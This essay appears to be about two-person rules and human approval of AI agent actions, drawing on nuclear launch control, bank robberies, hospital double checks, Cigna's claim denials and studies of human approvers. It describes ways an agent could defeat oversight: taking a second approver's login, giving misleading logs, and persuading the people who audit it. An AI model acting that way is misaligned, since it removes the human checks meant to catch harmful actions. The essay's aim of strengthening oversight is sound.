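This gave limited protection against an insider acting alone. An outsider had 100,000 possible codes to try, but each of the two insiders already knew three digits and had only 100 codes left to try. At ten seconds per attempt, an insider could try them all in less than 17 minutes, and the early mechanical locks didn't limit attempts.

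In 1979 the cryptographer Adi Shamir published a method without this weakness. It divides a secret into *n* shares so that any *k* of them recover it, while *k* − 1 reveal nothing about it. When *k* is two, the secret can be the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis, and each holder gets a different point on the line. Two points determine the line and therefore the secret, but lines through a single point can cross the axis at any height. Practical systems apply this idea to a finite set of numbers.

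ICANN, which coordinates the internet's naming system, splits a recovery key for that system among trusted representatives around the world. At least five of them must take part to recover the key.

Splitting a secret into shares also gives designers more ways to balance the risk of a leak against the risk of losing the secret. In the earlier example, five command posts that each held the whole code had a 4.9% chance of a leak in a year and a 3.1% chance that none would survive an attack. If each post instead held a share, and any two shares could reconstruct the code, the chance that at least two shares leaked would fall to about 0.1%, but the chance that fewer than two survived would rise to about 19%. A company that can wait for its approvers to return from holiday should find this trade-off easy to accept.

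### Two keys and two votes

In a Minuteman launch center, both officers have to turn their keys at the same time. The switches are 12 feet apart, according to the National Park Service and the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Launching Missiles*, which is too far for one person to turn both. Wellerstein (2018), in *Two-man rule*, notes that American missile silos enforce the two-person rule through regulation as well as this separation.

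The distance between the keys doesn't help if both officers agree to launch without authority. Their two keys therefore send only one "launch vote". A second vote has to come from another launch center or an airborne command center, so a rogue crew would need help from people elsewhere.

Wiese explains that several launch centers can also use their votes to override one that tries to block an authorized launch. The Air Force wants this so that one crew's refusal can't stop the President's order. This rule would be a poor model for approving an AI agent's actions, where a refusal may be the only sign that something is wrong.

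Suppose any two of a company's 20 engineers can approve a dangerous action, and each would wrongly approve a particular harmful request 10% of the time, independently of the others. Both members of a fixed pair would approve it 1% of the time, but an agent that can ask all 20 has about a 61% chance of getting two approvals. One refusal should therefore end the request, or at least be visible to everyone who sees the request afterwards.

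### The second person has to know the task

The Department of Defense calls the two-person rule the most important part of procedural security for nuclear weapons. Whenever anyone has authorized access to a weapon, at least two people must be present who know the task and have passed a reliability program. Each must be able to detect an incorrect or unauthorized action.

Pedersen considers this last requirement a major development, because a 1979 report for the Naval Surface Weapons Center had a two-man rule without it. A guard who doesn't know how to service a warhead can watch a technician do something dangerous and see nothing wrong. Similarly, a manager who doesn't know a database can approve a harmful command, and the company will have two approvals on record even though only one person could have spotted the mistake.

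Knowledge doesn't guarantee attention, either. The International Atomic Energy Agency recommends that teams working under the two-person rule rotate their members to reduce complacency.

### How robbers defeated two keyholders

In 1855 thieves stole gold from two safes on their way from London to Paris. Each safe had two locks with different keys. To stop anyone opening the safes on the train, the railway company kept one key in London and the other in Folkestone, where the gold was transferred to a ship. But Edward Ager, a career criminal, copied both keys. One railway employee helped him copy the London key, and another had left the Folkestone key in an unlocked cupboard. Officials discovered the loss when they weighed the boxes in France, but the case remained unsolved until Ager confessed 16 months later.

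Keeping two keys apart achieves little if someone can copy them. Digital credentials are even easier to copy than physical keys, and because the owner still has the original, nothing appears to be missing.

At the Brink's-Mat warehouse near Heathrow Airport in November 1983, two guards each knew part of the vault's combination. Six armed men poured flammable liquid over them and threatened their lives until the guards opened the vault. The robbers took three tons of gold. Another employee had told them which guards to threaten.

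In December 2004 a gang took relatives of two Northern Bank officials in Belfast hostage. Both officials had keys to the vault, and the next evening they let the robbers in after their colleagues had gone home. The robbers stole £26.5 million. Police later arrested one of the officials, Chris Ward, but a court found him not guilty of conspiring with the gang.

In the last two robberies, one group could threaten both keyholders, so the second keyholder added little protection. A time lock would have been more useful, since a threatened employee can't open the vault before the set hour. Keeping the two people apart also helps. Pedersen describes a credit union routine in which one employee checks the building in the morning while another watches from outside. A robber who catches the first employee still can't get into the vault, and the second can call the police. Minuteman's second launch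 vote provides a similar defense, because attackers who captured one launch center would still need a crew somewhere else.

When people approve software actions, deception is probably a more common danger than violence. An attacker who controls the page where people approve requests can deceive everyone who uses it. Bybit required several signatures, but that didn't help when the signers relied on the same false information.

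### Three approvals of the same mistake

In August 2020, Citibank sent almost $900 million to Revlon's lenders by mistake, most of it the bank's own money, though nobody had deceived or threatened its staff. The bank administered a $1.8 billion loan to the cosmetics company and had meant to send the lenders about $7.8 million in interest.

The payment required one person to enter it, a second to check it, and a third to give final approval. The software treated the transaction as a repayment of the whole loan unless the staff filled in three fields to redirect the principal to an internal account. They filled in only one. The trial judge, Jesse Furman, found that all three people believed this was enough. In *Citibank v. Brigade* (2022), the Second Circuit kept the substance of his findings on appeal.

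The second and third reviewers could confirm that the first had done what he intended, but they couldn't see that his intention rested on a wrong belief about the software, because they shared that belief. A fourth reviewer with the same training might well have approved the payment too.

Some lenders refused to return about $500 million. Mayer Brown's *2nd circ gives citi win in 500m revlon wire transfer fight* (2022) recounts that Judge Furman ruled in their favor in 2021, partly because it would have been "borderline irrational" for them to think that such a sophisticated bank had sent so much money by accident. The appeals court ruled for Citibank in September 2022, but the lenders' belief was understandable. Elaborate approval procedures can make other people less likely to question an approved payment.

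### How much a second reviewer adds

Let *m* be the share of harmful requests that each of two reviewers misses. If their errors are independent, both miss *m*² of the requests. If their errors have a correlation of *r*, the share that both miss is:

*m*² + *r* · *m*(1 − *m*)

The second term is the extra overlap that comes from the reviewers making the same mistakes. At *r* = 1 they miss exactly the same requests, and the formula reduces to *m*, so the second reviewer adds nothing.

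| Each reviewer misses | Both miss if *r* = 0 | Both miss if *r* = 0.5 | Both miss if *r* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 5.5% | 10% |
| 86.4% | 75% | 81% | 86.4% |

For the careful reviewers in the first row, a moderate correlation between their errors makes a joint miss more than five times as likely. The second row uses the miss rate of the paid testers in Anthropic's experiment. Two reviewers like that would let most of the harmful requests through even if their errors were independent.

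It would take 16 such reviewers, all independent, to do as well as one reviewer who misses 10%. A company with inattentive approvers should make them more attentive before adding more. Once they are reasonably good, it makes sense to look for a second person with different training, different information or a different tool.

### What hospitals have measured

Hospitals have tested two-person checks for mistakes more thoroughly than most other organizations. Many require two nurses to verify a drug before a patient receives it. *Outdated, overused and ineffective* (Westbrook, 2026) argues that hospitals should stop requiring the second nurse's check, based partly on a large study Westbrook and her colleagues published in 2021.

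Observers followed 298 nurses at a children's hospital in Sydney as they gave 5,140 doses to 1,523 patients. A reviewer who didn't know which doses had been double-checked then compared the doses with the patients' records. The hospital required an independent double check for 3,563 of the doses, in which the second nurse checks without hearing details from the first. Only 36 of those doses (1%) received an independent check. Another 92.5% received what researchers call a "primed" check, in which the first nurse told the second something about what they were checking.

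Where the hospital required a double check, nurses made about 72 errors per 100 doses with a complete check and 71 with an incomplete check or none. Errors included any departure from the prescription, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy, so many may have been small. After adjusting for differences between patients, nurses and circumstances, the researchers estimated that the odds of an error were 11% lower with a double check. The plausible range was from 35% lower to 21% higher, so a useful benefit is still possible. Only 231 of these doses had an incomplete check or none, a fairly small group for comparison.

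When a second check was optional, the error rate was 29 per 100 doses when nurses asked for one and 37 when they didn't. Inexperienced nurses were more likely to ask. The rate may have been lower with a check because a nurse who asks has a specific doubt, which gives the second nurse something to look for. But nurses may also have asked in calmer moments, since those doing two things at once were less likely to ask.

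A later trial, *Is independent double checking superior to single checking* (Westbrook, McMullan and colleagues, 2026), tested the independent checks that had been rare in practice. In it, 82 nurses from two children's hospitals did simulated medication rounds with planted errors. Nurses caught 66.3% of the errors when checking alone and 77.7% when two checked independently.

The whole improvement came from nurses with at least five years' experience:

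| Nurses | Errors caught by a single check | Errors caught by an independent double check |
|---|---|---|
| Under five years' experience | 73.0% | 67.0% |
| Five years or more | 63.2% | 82.5% |

The drop for the less experienced nurses was small enough to be due to chance. The independent check took about five minutes longer for each set of drugs.

Overall, a single check missed 33.7% of the errors and a double check missed 22.3%. If the nurses had been just as careful in pairs and their misses had been independent, a double check would have missed only about 11%. Using the actual result in the formula gives a rough estimate of 0.49 for *r*. However, the nurses may also have been less careful in pairs. If each had missed 47% of the errors instead of 34%, the result would have been the same with no correlation.

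Westbrook's article is more negative about double checks than this trial seems to justify, since pairs who actually checked independently missed about a third fewer errors. Her practical objection is stronger, because the nurses overwhelmingly said that independent checks weren't feasible on a busy ward. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, reviewed 14 studies and found that interruptions, time pressure and the lack of an available second nurse hindered double-checking. They recommend requiring double checks only in riskier situations and providing the staff and time to do them properly.

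Summaries of the older evidence differ. PSQH's *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers From Using Them* counts two good studies in favor of double checks. Zhao and colleagues count only one with a significant benefit in what appears to be the same set of studies. Westbrook also cites an American children's intensive care unit that stopped requiring double checks for high-risk drugs. Over 40 months and 4,417 patients, researchers found no increase in errors or deaths. Researchers are now running a feasibility study, listed on the trial registry ISRCTN, to prepare for a randomized trial of reducing routine double checks.

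Approving an agent's command differs from checking a syringe, and there is no comparable trial with pairs of software engineers. But priming is easy to recognize in software. A second approver who sees the agent's summary and a colleague's name with a green tick has two reasons to believe the request is fine before checking it. The EU's rule on biometric matches at least requires two people to verify each match separately, whereas the nurses in Sydney almost never did their checks separately.

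### Making the second check independent

Software can enforce more independence than a hospital ward can. Pedersen describes ISE-T ("I See Everything Twice"), a system by Potter, Bellovin and Nieh for computer administrators. When one administrator makes a change, a second has to make the same change separately on a copy of the system, rather than approve the first one's work. The change takes effect only if the two versions match.

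The researchers asked users to install a back door, a hidden way into the system, without telling them what kind. No two users chose the same kind, so ISE-T detected every back door. This is encouraging evidence that ISE-T can catch a lone saboteur, but two administrators who planned the attack together could have avoided detection by making identical changes.

ISE-T would also have trouble catching an error like Citibank's. If both administrators believed that one field was enough, they would fill in the same field and their work would match. Doing the work twice catches slips and differences of opinion, but not a mistaken belief that both people share. To catch that, the second check has to use different evidence. Citibank's reviewers would have learned more from a screen showing that almost $900 million was about to leave the bank than from another look at the fields.

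Doing everything twice takes a lot of work, so it's realistic only for rare actions. An easier measure is to hide the first approver's decision and comments until the second has decided. The second approver can still be careless, but has to decide without knowing what the first thought.

### When a second person makes things worse

People may put less effort into a check that they share with someone else, which psychologists call "social loafing". In the medication trial, nurses with less than five years' experience caught 26% more errors when checking alone than when they were the first of two checkers. Two people can be less safe than one if both relax enough.

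Two reviewers can do worse than one if each becomes less careful, and how large the drop must be depends on how careful they were to begin with. If a reviewer working alone misses 10% of harmful requests, two such reviewers with independent errors would do worse than one only if each missed more than about 32%. With a correlation of 0.5 between their errors, that threshold falls to about 17%. If a reviewer working alone already misses 86.4%, a rise to 93% would cancel the benefit of adding a second, even with independent errors.

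The trial suggests that this can happen with inexperienced staff, but not that it usually does, since pairs did better overall. Telling each approver that a colleague will catch anything they miss would be a particularly bad idea.

Requiring a second person may also create a new danger, because it gives that person access. After a Germanwings co-pilot crashed an airliner in 2015 while alone in the cockpit, European regulators recommended keeping two people there. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, objected that the second person might be a crew member who had been vetted less thoroughly and did not know how to fly. In a survey by the European regulator, in which 86% of respondents were pilots, many said the rule "introduces more risks than it mitigates". In late 2016 the regulator proposed letting airlines decide for themselves.

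Pedersen replies that screening pilots isn't an adequate substitute, because the co-pilot was listed as "100 percent fit" in the airline group's own records. That is a good reason to want a second safeguard, but it doesn't answer the pilots' objection to this one. A crew member who can reach the controls but can't recognize a dangerous maneuver adds some risk and may not prevent much. The nuclear rule avoids part of this problem by requiring both people to know the task and pass the same kind of screening.

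Biological laboratories have had a similar argument. In 2009 a US Defense Science Board task force called the two-person rule "onerous", costly and physically dangerous for the second person, who has to be near the pathogens. It thought video monitoring could detect and deter misuse better, but it also listed the rule as a possible way to improve protection against insiders. That year, officials at Canada's highest-security laboratory learned that a researcher had left almost four months earlier with 22 vials of biological material, and nobody had noticed the vials were missing.

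The objection about access is weaker for software, because a company can let someone refuse an action without giving them the means to carry it out. For example, an engineer who can only block deletions can delay useful work but can't delete the database.

### Who counts as the second person

Two-person control requires approval from someone other than the person who gave the agent its task. Suppose a developer asks an agent to write a cleanup script, reads the agent's summary and approves the script. Both have examined it, but only one person has authorized it. If the developer intends harm, the agent may comply, and if the developer has misunderstood the database, the agent may start from the same misunderstanding.

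The agent also must not be able to give either approval itself. If it works under the first engineer's account and finds the second engineer's login on a shared machine, it can give both, much as Ager obtained both keys in 1855. Giving the two approvers separate devices makes this less likely, and also makes it harder for one compromised computer to show both people false information.

Adding an automated reviewer can help because its mistakes may differ from a person's. For example, most of the misses that Anthropic examined concerned consent, which the user can judge better.

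But the person still has to be attentive. In Anthropic's experiment, auto mode missed 11% of the dangerous commands. If a person then reviewed everything it allowed and missed 86.4% of the dangerous commands that remained, about 9.5% of the original total would still get through, assuming the two make errors independently. If the person missed only 10%, that would fall to 1.1%.

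## Giving the approver the means to refuse

People often approve dangerous requests that they have the power to refuse. Anthropic's experiment with paid testers is the largest attempt to measure how often this happens. The company's methods affect how reliable the 13.6% refusal rate is.

### One dangerous command in an ordinary session

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment, not on their own code. They knew someone was evaluating them, but not for which behavior. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran, even when approved.

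Only 143 testers refused the dangerous commands, while auto mode, Anthropic's automated reviewer, blocked 937 of the same 1,053. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session but about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode did equally well throughout the session.

Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, which is enough to work out the full comparison:

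| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Testers and auto mode both missed the same 110 commands, or 10.4%, slightly more than the 9.5% we would expect if their mistakes were independent. Testers refused 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked but only 5% of those it allowed, where a second opinion would have mattered most. The 5% is based on only six refusals, so the true rate could easily be twice as high.

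It's hard to know how well the 13.6% applies to real work. The testers had no data of their own to lose, and they may have reasonably assumed that nothing in a study could do much damage. An engineer working on a live system would probably look harder. But people tend to be more careful when they know they are being evaluated, and real dangers are often less obvious than the ones in the study. The drop from 17% to 5% may also overstate the effect of fatigue, because testers who click quickly reach their fiftieth prompt sooner.

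Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, which it used to justify making auto mode the default. The company doesn't report how many harmless commands auto mode would have blocked in the same sessions, and a reviewer that blocked everything would have scored 100%. This weakens the comparison between people and auto mode more than it weakens the finding about people. Even if engineers doing real work refused three times as often as the testers, they would still approve most of the dangerous commands.

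### Reading carefully and still accepting

Some of the testers had probably stopped reading the prompts, as people do with any message they have dismissed dozens of times. Showing fewer prompts should help with that, but it would do less to reduce automation bias, the tendency to rely too readily on a machine's output even after looking at it. The EU's AI Act requires that human overseers be able to watch for this bias.

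*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) examines how well people find an agent's mistakes when that is their only task. It reports three studies using Magentic-UI, a web-browsing agent from Microsoft. Each study had 12 participants, who all worked at a large technology firm and had some experience with agents.

In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once and could change the agent's plan or take over its browser. Working together, participants and the agent made errors in one of nine completed pizza orders, five of ten lists of tuna recipes, and ten of twelve calculations of a family's savings from aquarium passes. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it, which three participants noticed. In the failed pizza order, the agent added only two items to the cart, but its log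 listed three, and the participant believed the log.

The second study tested three ways of summarizing a finished task: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a short text with links to evidence, and a "specification" that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants recognized 39% of the wrong answers as wrong with the flowchart, 52% with the linked text and 65% with the specification. The study used different tasks for each type of summary, so task difficulty may explain some of the difference. The participants' explanations are more informative. Those who accepted a wrong answer often wrote that the agent's process had seemed reasonable.

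In the third study, the researchers linked the specification to the agent's log and screenshots and compared this new display with the ordinary one. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with each display, and half of the answers were wrong. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages and averages.

| | Ordinary display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Answers judged correctly | 35 of 48 | 37 of 48 |
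| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Average time to catch a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence after accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The new display saved time but didn't help participants catch any more errors. In the two extra correct judgments, participants accepted right answers that people using the ordinary display had rejected. Participants who accepted a wrong answer also became more confident in it, and the time saved isn't worth that if confident approvers are less likely to ask a colleague.

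With so few participants, the results are imprecise. The effect on accuracy could be anything from moderately harmful to very helpful, and the plausible range for the rise in misplaced confidence only just excludes zero. Participants were also judging answers to questions, not commands about to run. The display may have failed to help because the researchers wrote its annotations by hand, following the agent's own reasoning. If that reasoning falsely claimed that a requirement was met, participants saw a green check mark beside it.

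Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues also cite a review of 106 experiments in which people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two did alone. A company therefore can't assume that adding a person to a good automated reviewer will improve its decisions.

### A doctor's signature in 1.2 seconds

Many US states require a doctor to review a health insurance claim before the insurer refuses it on medical grounds. In March 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported how doctors at Cigna, one of the largest insurers, carried out these reviews. Cigna's PxDx ("procedure to diagnosis") system compared each test or treatment with a list of diagnoses that Cigna thought justified it. If the patient's diagnosis wasn't on the list, the system denied payment and sent the denial to a company doctor to sign.

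Internal documents showed that Cigna's doctors had denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Former employees said the doctors signed the denials in batches without seeing the patients' records, and one former Cigna doctor said, "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 ..."

Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive whose team built the system, explained that a conventional review could cost more than a cheap test, so Cigna had been paying many of these claims. Once a denial took only a second, refusing them saved money. The old requirement had protected patients partly because a real review was expensive, and PxDx removed that expense while keeping the signature.

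One of the patients was Nick van Terheyden, himself a doctor. Cigna called his $350 vitamin D test medically unnecessary, although it had found a deficiency. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier deficiency, and an outside reviewer overturned it seven months after the test. Cigna had estimated that only 5% of patients would appeal a PxDx denial.

Cigna replied that the reporting was full of errors. It said that PxDx covers only about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, and that nobody goes without care because the review happens after treatment. It also said that it pays 94% of the claims automatically and that most patients owe nothing extra after a denial. According to Cigna, its doctors review the claims where the codes don't match and have no incentive to deny them.

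These points make the harm look smaller, but they don't show that the doctors exercised judgment. The 94% are claims that the software approved without a doctor. Cigna doesn't say how many of the remaining 6% a doctor looked at and decided to pay, which would be a more useful figure.

#### What courts and legislatures have done

Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. Cigna argued that its doctors made the decisions, as its insurance plans promised. Judge Dale Drozd rejected this reading of the plans in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025). Cigna's reading would let an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". Drozd added that doctors who spend 1.2 seconds on a request can't even oversee the algorithm.

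At that stage the judge had to assume that the patients' allegations were true, so he didn't decide what Cigna's doctors had done. He also dismissed some claims, including three patients' claims over PxDx, because Cigna had provided evidence that the system never handled their bills. Cigna (2025) has since denied breaking federal benefits law. In August 2026 the two sides were still questioning witnesses. In their *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), they proposed arguing until March 2027 over whether the case can proceed as a class action.

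State legislatures have moved faster. Since January 2025, California has prohibited insurers from denying coverage solely on the basis of AI, as Macasero (2025) reported in *New California law prohibits using AI as basis to deny health insurance claims*. The Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Artificial Intelligence Use in Health Insurance* (2026) lists four states that restricted AI denials in 2025, and Becker's *7 AI health insurance state laws passed in 2026* lists seven more laws.

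Iowa's law prohibits using AI as the "sole basis" for a denial, but an insurer could argue that a doctor's signature, however quick, means AI was not the sole basis. An insurer could also argue that its software isn't AI, as Cigna says of PxDx. Arizona's law avoids both problems. According to the American Medical Association, it requires a medical director to review each denial individually and exercise independent medical judgment, without relying solely on recommendations from any other source, which would include simple code-matching software.

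Utah will require independent judgment from January 2027. According to National Law Review, the requirement is part of the state's law on approving treatment in advance, whereas PxDx reviews bills after treatment. An Oklahoma bill described by Mondaq would have a qualified person review every determination but would let that person rely entirely on the AI's output, so the law would allow a check that only ratifies. Congress may also override some of these laws. KFF's *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026) notes that the Trump administration has recommended a federal policy that would preempt many state AI laws.

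### Time and competence

The Cigna case shows that an approver needs time, since nobody can read a patient's file in 1.2 seconds. It's much harder to say how long is enough. Participants in the third Magentic-UI study took about four minutes to catch a wrong answer. At that rate, 100 permission prompts would take almost seven hours, which is a good reason to ask for approval less often.

The evidence that extra time improves decisions is weak. With the ordinary display, participants who accepted a wrong answer spent 252 seconds on it, while those who caught the error spent 271. With the new display, the times were 234 and 230 seconds. Participants often checked the easy parts, such as the arithmetic, and missed a mistake elsewhere. Approvers seem to need time, but they also have to know where to look.

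The evidence is mixed on whether competence makes approvers better at catching errors. An approver who can't read a command has little chance of spotting what is wrong with it, which is why the nuclear two-person rule requires both people to know the task. But when nurses in the medication trial checked alone, the more experienced ones caught fewer errors than the less experienced ones. Cigna's doctors were qualified to judge the claims, but their expertise made no difference because they never opened the files.

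Refusing also takes less skill than doing the work correctly. The three participants who noticed the agent's guess about the aquarium price didn't work out the right answer themselves. But if the agent had been asking for permission to buy the passes, the guess would have been reason enough for them to refuse.

### Information that doesn't come from the agent

An approver who reads only the agent's description can check whether it makes sense, but not whether it is true. Approval failed this way for the pizza order and, on a much larger scale, for the Bybit transfer, where the signers relied on a false display. These cases are good evidence that relying on a single source of information is dangerous. There is less evidence about how much a second source helps, because none of these studies compared approvers who were given independent information with approvers who were not.

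Research on persuasion gives a further reason for caution. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with human persuaders in four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI model, and rated it again. Elite competitive debaters, who had chosen the topics and researched them in advance, moved people 8.3 points more than a neutral chat did. The AI models moved people 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

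In the fourth experiment, people could donate some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional fundraisers raised the average donation by about 7 pence, and the AI by about 21 pence.

The models' advantage seems to come from how much information they can produce. They made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited a model to human speed and message length, it made about 12 and lost its advantage over the debaters. Accuracy mattered surprisingly little. People were hardly more likely to feel that their partner had made things up when more of its claims were false (a correlation of 0.05).

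The experiments are only indirect evidence because they didn't involve approving an agent's actions. The researchers had told the models to persuade, and an engineer can check a database more directly than someone discussing politics can check the state of the country. Most of the effect on opinions also faded within months, but an approver has to be persuaded for only a few seconds to authorize a deletion. Hackenburg and colleagues raise the possibility that an AI system with the wrong objectives could influence the people who audit it.

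A company can reduce this risk by having ordinary software, not the agent, fill in most of the approval screen. For a deletion, it could show the database's name, the number of records and the date of the last backup outside the agent's reach. The agent could still explain its reasons briefly below these facts. Anthropic already hides the agent's commentary from its automated reviewer because the commentary might lead the reviewer to a bad decision, and there is no obvious reason to expect people to resist it better. A length limit alone wouldn't be enough, since the restricted model was still as persuasive as a trained debater.

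### Authority, and no penalty for using it

An approver needs authority partly by definition, since someone who can't stop the action isn't providing a binding check. There is also some field evidence. Passi and Singh conclude from their work in a biology laboratory that people can oversee a system effectively only if they understand it, can see what it does, can control it and can intervene in time. They argue that the companies that build and deploy agents should share responsibility for oversight, instead of leaving it all to the user. These conclusions are sensible, but they rest on one laboratory, and we can't tell from them how much each requirement contributes.

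Approvers also need a third option besides saying yes or stopping the work. When Magentic-UI paused for approval, several participants in the first study wanted to suggest an alternative, not just accept or reject the agent's proposal. This evidence is limited, but it fits with how freely people send plans back for changes. A "no, do it this way" button makes refusal easier for everyone.

Whether approvers use their authority depends on what happens to them when they do. Let *p* be the chance that a request is harmful, *H* the cost of approving a harmful one and *C* the cost of refusing a harmless one. Refusing is the better choice when:

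*p* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *C*

If a bad deletion would cost a company $100,000 and an unnecessary refusal would cost it $50 in lost time, the approver should refuse whenever the chance of harm is above about 0.05%. But the approver may face different consequences from the company. If a manager complains about every delay and never traces a bad deletion back to the person who approved it, *H*, the harm from a bad deletion, is close to zero for the approver, who is then safer approving even a very suspicious request.

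Cigna sent its medical directors a monthly scorecard showing how many PxDx cases each had handled. Such a scorecard rewards speed, even if Cigna is right that it gave the directors no incentive to deny claims, because the quickest way to handle a batch of denials was to sign it. People can also be punished just for asking questions. In the 1970s, the Air Force removed Major Harold Hering from missile training after he asked how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president.

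Of the conditions for a real refusal, this one has the weakest direct evidence. The evidence consists of individual cases, and none of the studies above tested how approvers respond to different penalties. But the incentive is easy to understand, and fixing it takes little effort. A manager can treat unnecessary refusals as a normal part of the check and leave the number of approvals out of performance reviews.

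### When the work is beyond the approver

Even with all of this in place, an approver may not understand the work. Many people who ask an agent to reorganize a database couldn't have written the code, and as agents improve, fewer people will be able to tell whether the result is right. One could argue that asking for their approval is therefore pointless, because they can only trust the agent or refuse everything.

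One reply is that people can judge an action's scope, reversibility and purpose without judging all the work behind it. Suppose an AI agent is asked to speed up a slow web page and requests approval to run a 300-line script on the customer database. An engineer who can't follow the script can still ask what it can change, whether the company could undo the changes, and why speeding up a page requires touching customer records.

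The engineer can answer the first two questions without relying on the agent, by checking the permissions of the account that will run the script and testing whether the backup restores. The third is about what the engineer wanted, which the engineer knows best. Help with this question is also the most useful to an automated reviewer, because the reviewer has to infer consent. The paid testers rarely gave that help, but they were doing someone else's exercise and may have had no wishes of their own to compare the command with.

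The reply works well for actions that are dangerous because of what they affect, but less well when the danger comes from flaws in the work. The agent that priced the aquarium passes stayed within its task and changed nothing, but it still got the answer wrong. Likewise, a software update with a subtle security flaw can have the right scope and a legitimate purpose, and the company can reverse it until an attacker finds the flaw.

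Reversibility can be difficult to judge too, since in the PocketOS case it depended on which interface the request came through.

An approval should therefore count only for what the approver was able to judge. For the rest, the company needs other evidence, such as automated tests, a specialist's review or a gradual release that keeps any mistake small. If the company has no such evidence and the action is irreversible, an approver who can't tell whether the action is safe has a good enough reason to refuse.

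## Deciding who holds the authority and what happens in an emergency

An approver can refuse a request only if it reaches them, and they may be asleep, on a plane or dead. Every organization also has someone at the top whose decisions need nobody's approval. The United States has had to decide who has the final word on nuclear weapons and what its forces should do if that person doesn't answer. It has changed its policy for when that person doesn't answer more than once.

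### Always and never

Under the always/never rule, a weapon has to work every time the President orders it and at no other time. Either half would be easy to satisfy alone, the first by leaving the weapon unlocked and the second by dismantling it, but most measures that help with one half make the other harder to satisfy.

| Design choice | Failure it makes less likely | Failure it makes more likely |
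|---|---|---|
| Keep the unlock code away from the crew | A crew launches without an order | A valid order fails because the code doesn't arrive |
| Require votes from two launch centers | One rogue crew launches alone | A valid order fails because only one center survives |
| Let other crews override a crew that blocks a launch | One crew defeats a valid order | A crew's justified refusal has no effect |
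| Let commanders act if they can't reach the President | An attack on Washington prevents retaliation | A commander starts a nuclear war by mistake |

The override in the third row shows which half the Air Force puts first once the President has given an order.

Better communications are an exception, because they make it easier both to deliver a real order and to insist on one.

### The person the locks don't restrain

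The people who handle American nuclear weapons go through medical and psychological screening, work in pairs and need codes that someone else holds. None of these safeguards applies to the President, who can order a nuclear strike without consulting anyone, "even if every advisor in the room objects", as Knight-Boyle writes in *All the King’s Weapons*, a history of launch authority from the Federation of American Scientists. This power, called sole authority, rests mostly on policy and custom. Its usual legal basis is the President's constitutional role as commander-in-chief.

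The president's sole authority to order a nuclear strike began as a restraint on the military. The secretary of war and the Army chief of staff approved the order to bomb Hiroshima, and General Leslie Groves, who ran the bomb project, later described President Truman's part as "a decision not to upset the existing plans". In Baum and Laux's terms, Truman was a switch, because he could stop a process that would otherwise go ahead without him. On 10 August 1945, the day after the Nagasaki bombing, he became a gate, because the next bombing could not go ahead without his approval. The Army chief of staff wrote on a memo about the third bomb that nobody was to release it over Japan "without express authority from the President".

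In 1948 Truman refused to hand nuclear weapons over to the military, saying he didn't want "some dashing lieutenant colonel" to decide when to drop one. The weapons had no locks yet, so whoever had one could use it. Knight-Boyle points out that the usual argument for sole authority is now speed, because one person can answer an attack faster than a committee can.

*Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority* (Blair, 2018) describes a fast launch process. The President talks to whichever advisers have joined an emergency call and chooses an option. The Pentagon's war room checks the President's identity against a code card and sends the order straight to the crews. As many as 400 land-based missiles could leave their silos within five minutes of the decision. The people between the President and the missiles check who gave the order, so in this report's terms they are a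 ratifying check on the decision.

The secretary of defense probably does not have to confirm a President's order to use nuclear weapons, although many people assume so. Wellerstein (2017), in *The President and the Bomb, Part III*, looked for documents that would settle the question. A 1974 Pentagon directive puts the secretary in the chain of command, between the President and the Joint Chiefs of Staff. But in Air Force doctrine from 2015, the order passes from the President through the chairman of the Joint Chiefs to the commanders, with no mention of the secretary. William Perry, a former secretary of defense, also told Wellerstein that the secretary isn't in the chain and that an objection would have no legal or practical effect. The doctrine and Perry's account are good evidence, although later versions of the 1974 directive appear to be classified.

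Advisers also can't dissuade the President if they aren't on the emergency call. Blair says that in exercises and real missile alerts over the previous decade, notifications often failed to reach key advisers in time. Sometimes none joined the call, which left the President alone with the head of Strategic Command.

The President's sole authority to order a nuclear launch also rests more on law than on technology. The war room and its alternate command centers hold all the codes in a launch order, and crews who receive matching codes assume that the President sent them. So the coded locks restrain the crews, while procedures and colleagues presumably restrain the command center staff.

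### Major Hering's question

In 1973, while training at Vandenberg Air Force Base in California to become a Minuteman launch officer, Major Harold Hering asked how he could know that a launch order was legal, considered and sane. When the answers didn't satisfy him, he kept asking, so the Air Force disqualified him from missile duty and eventually forced him out. Congress looked at his case in 1976 during hearings on presidential authority. Wellerstein, who tracked Hering down four decades later, thinks the case illustrates what "reliability" means for people who work with nuclear weapons.

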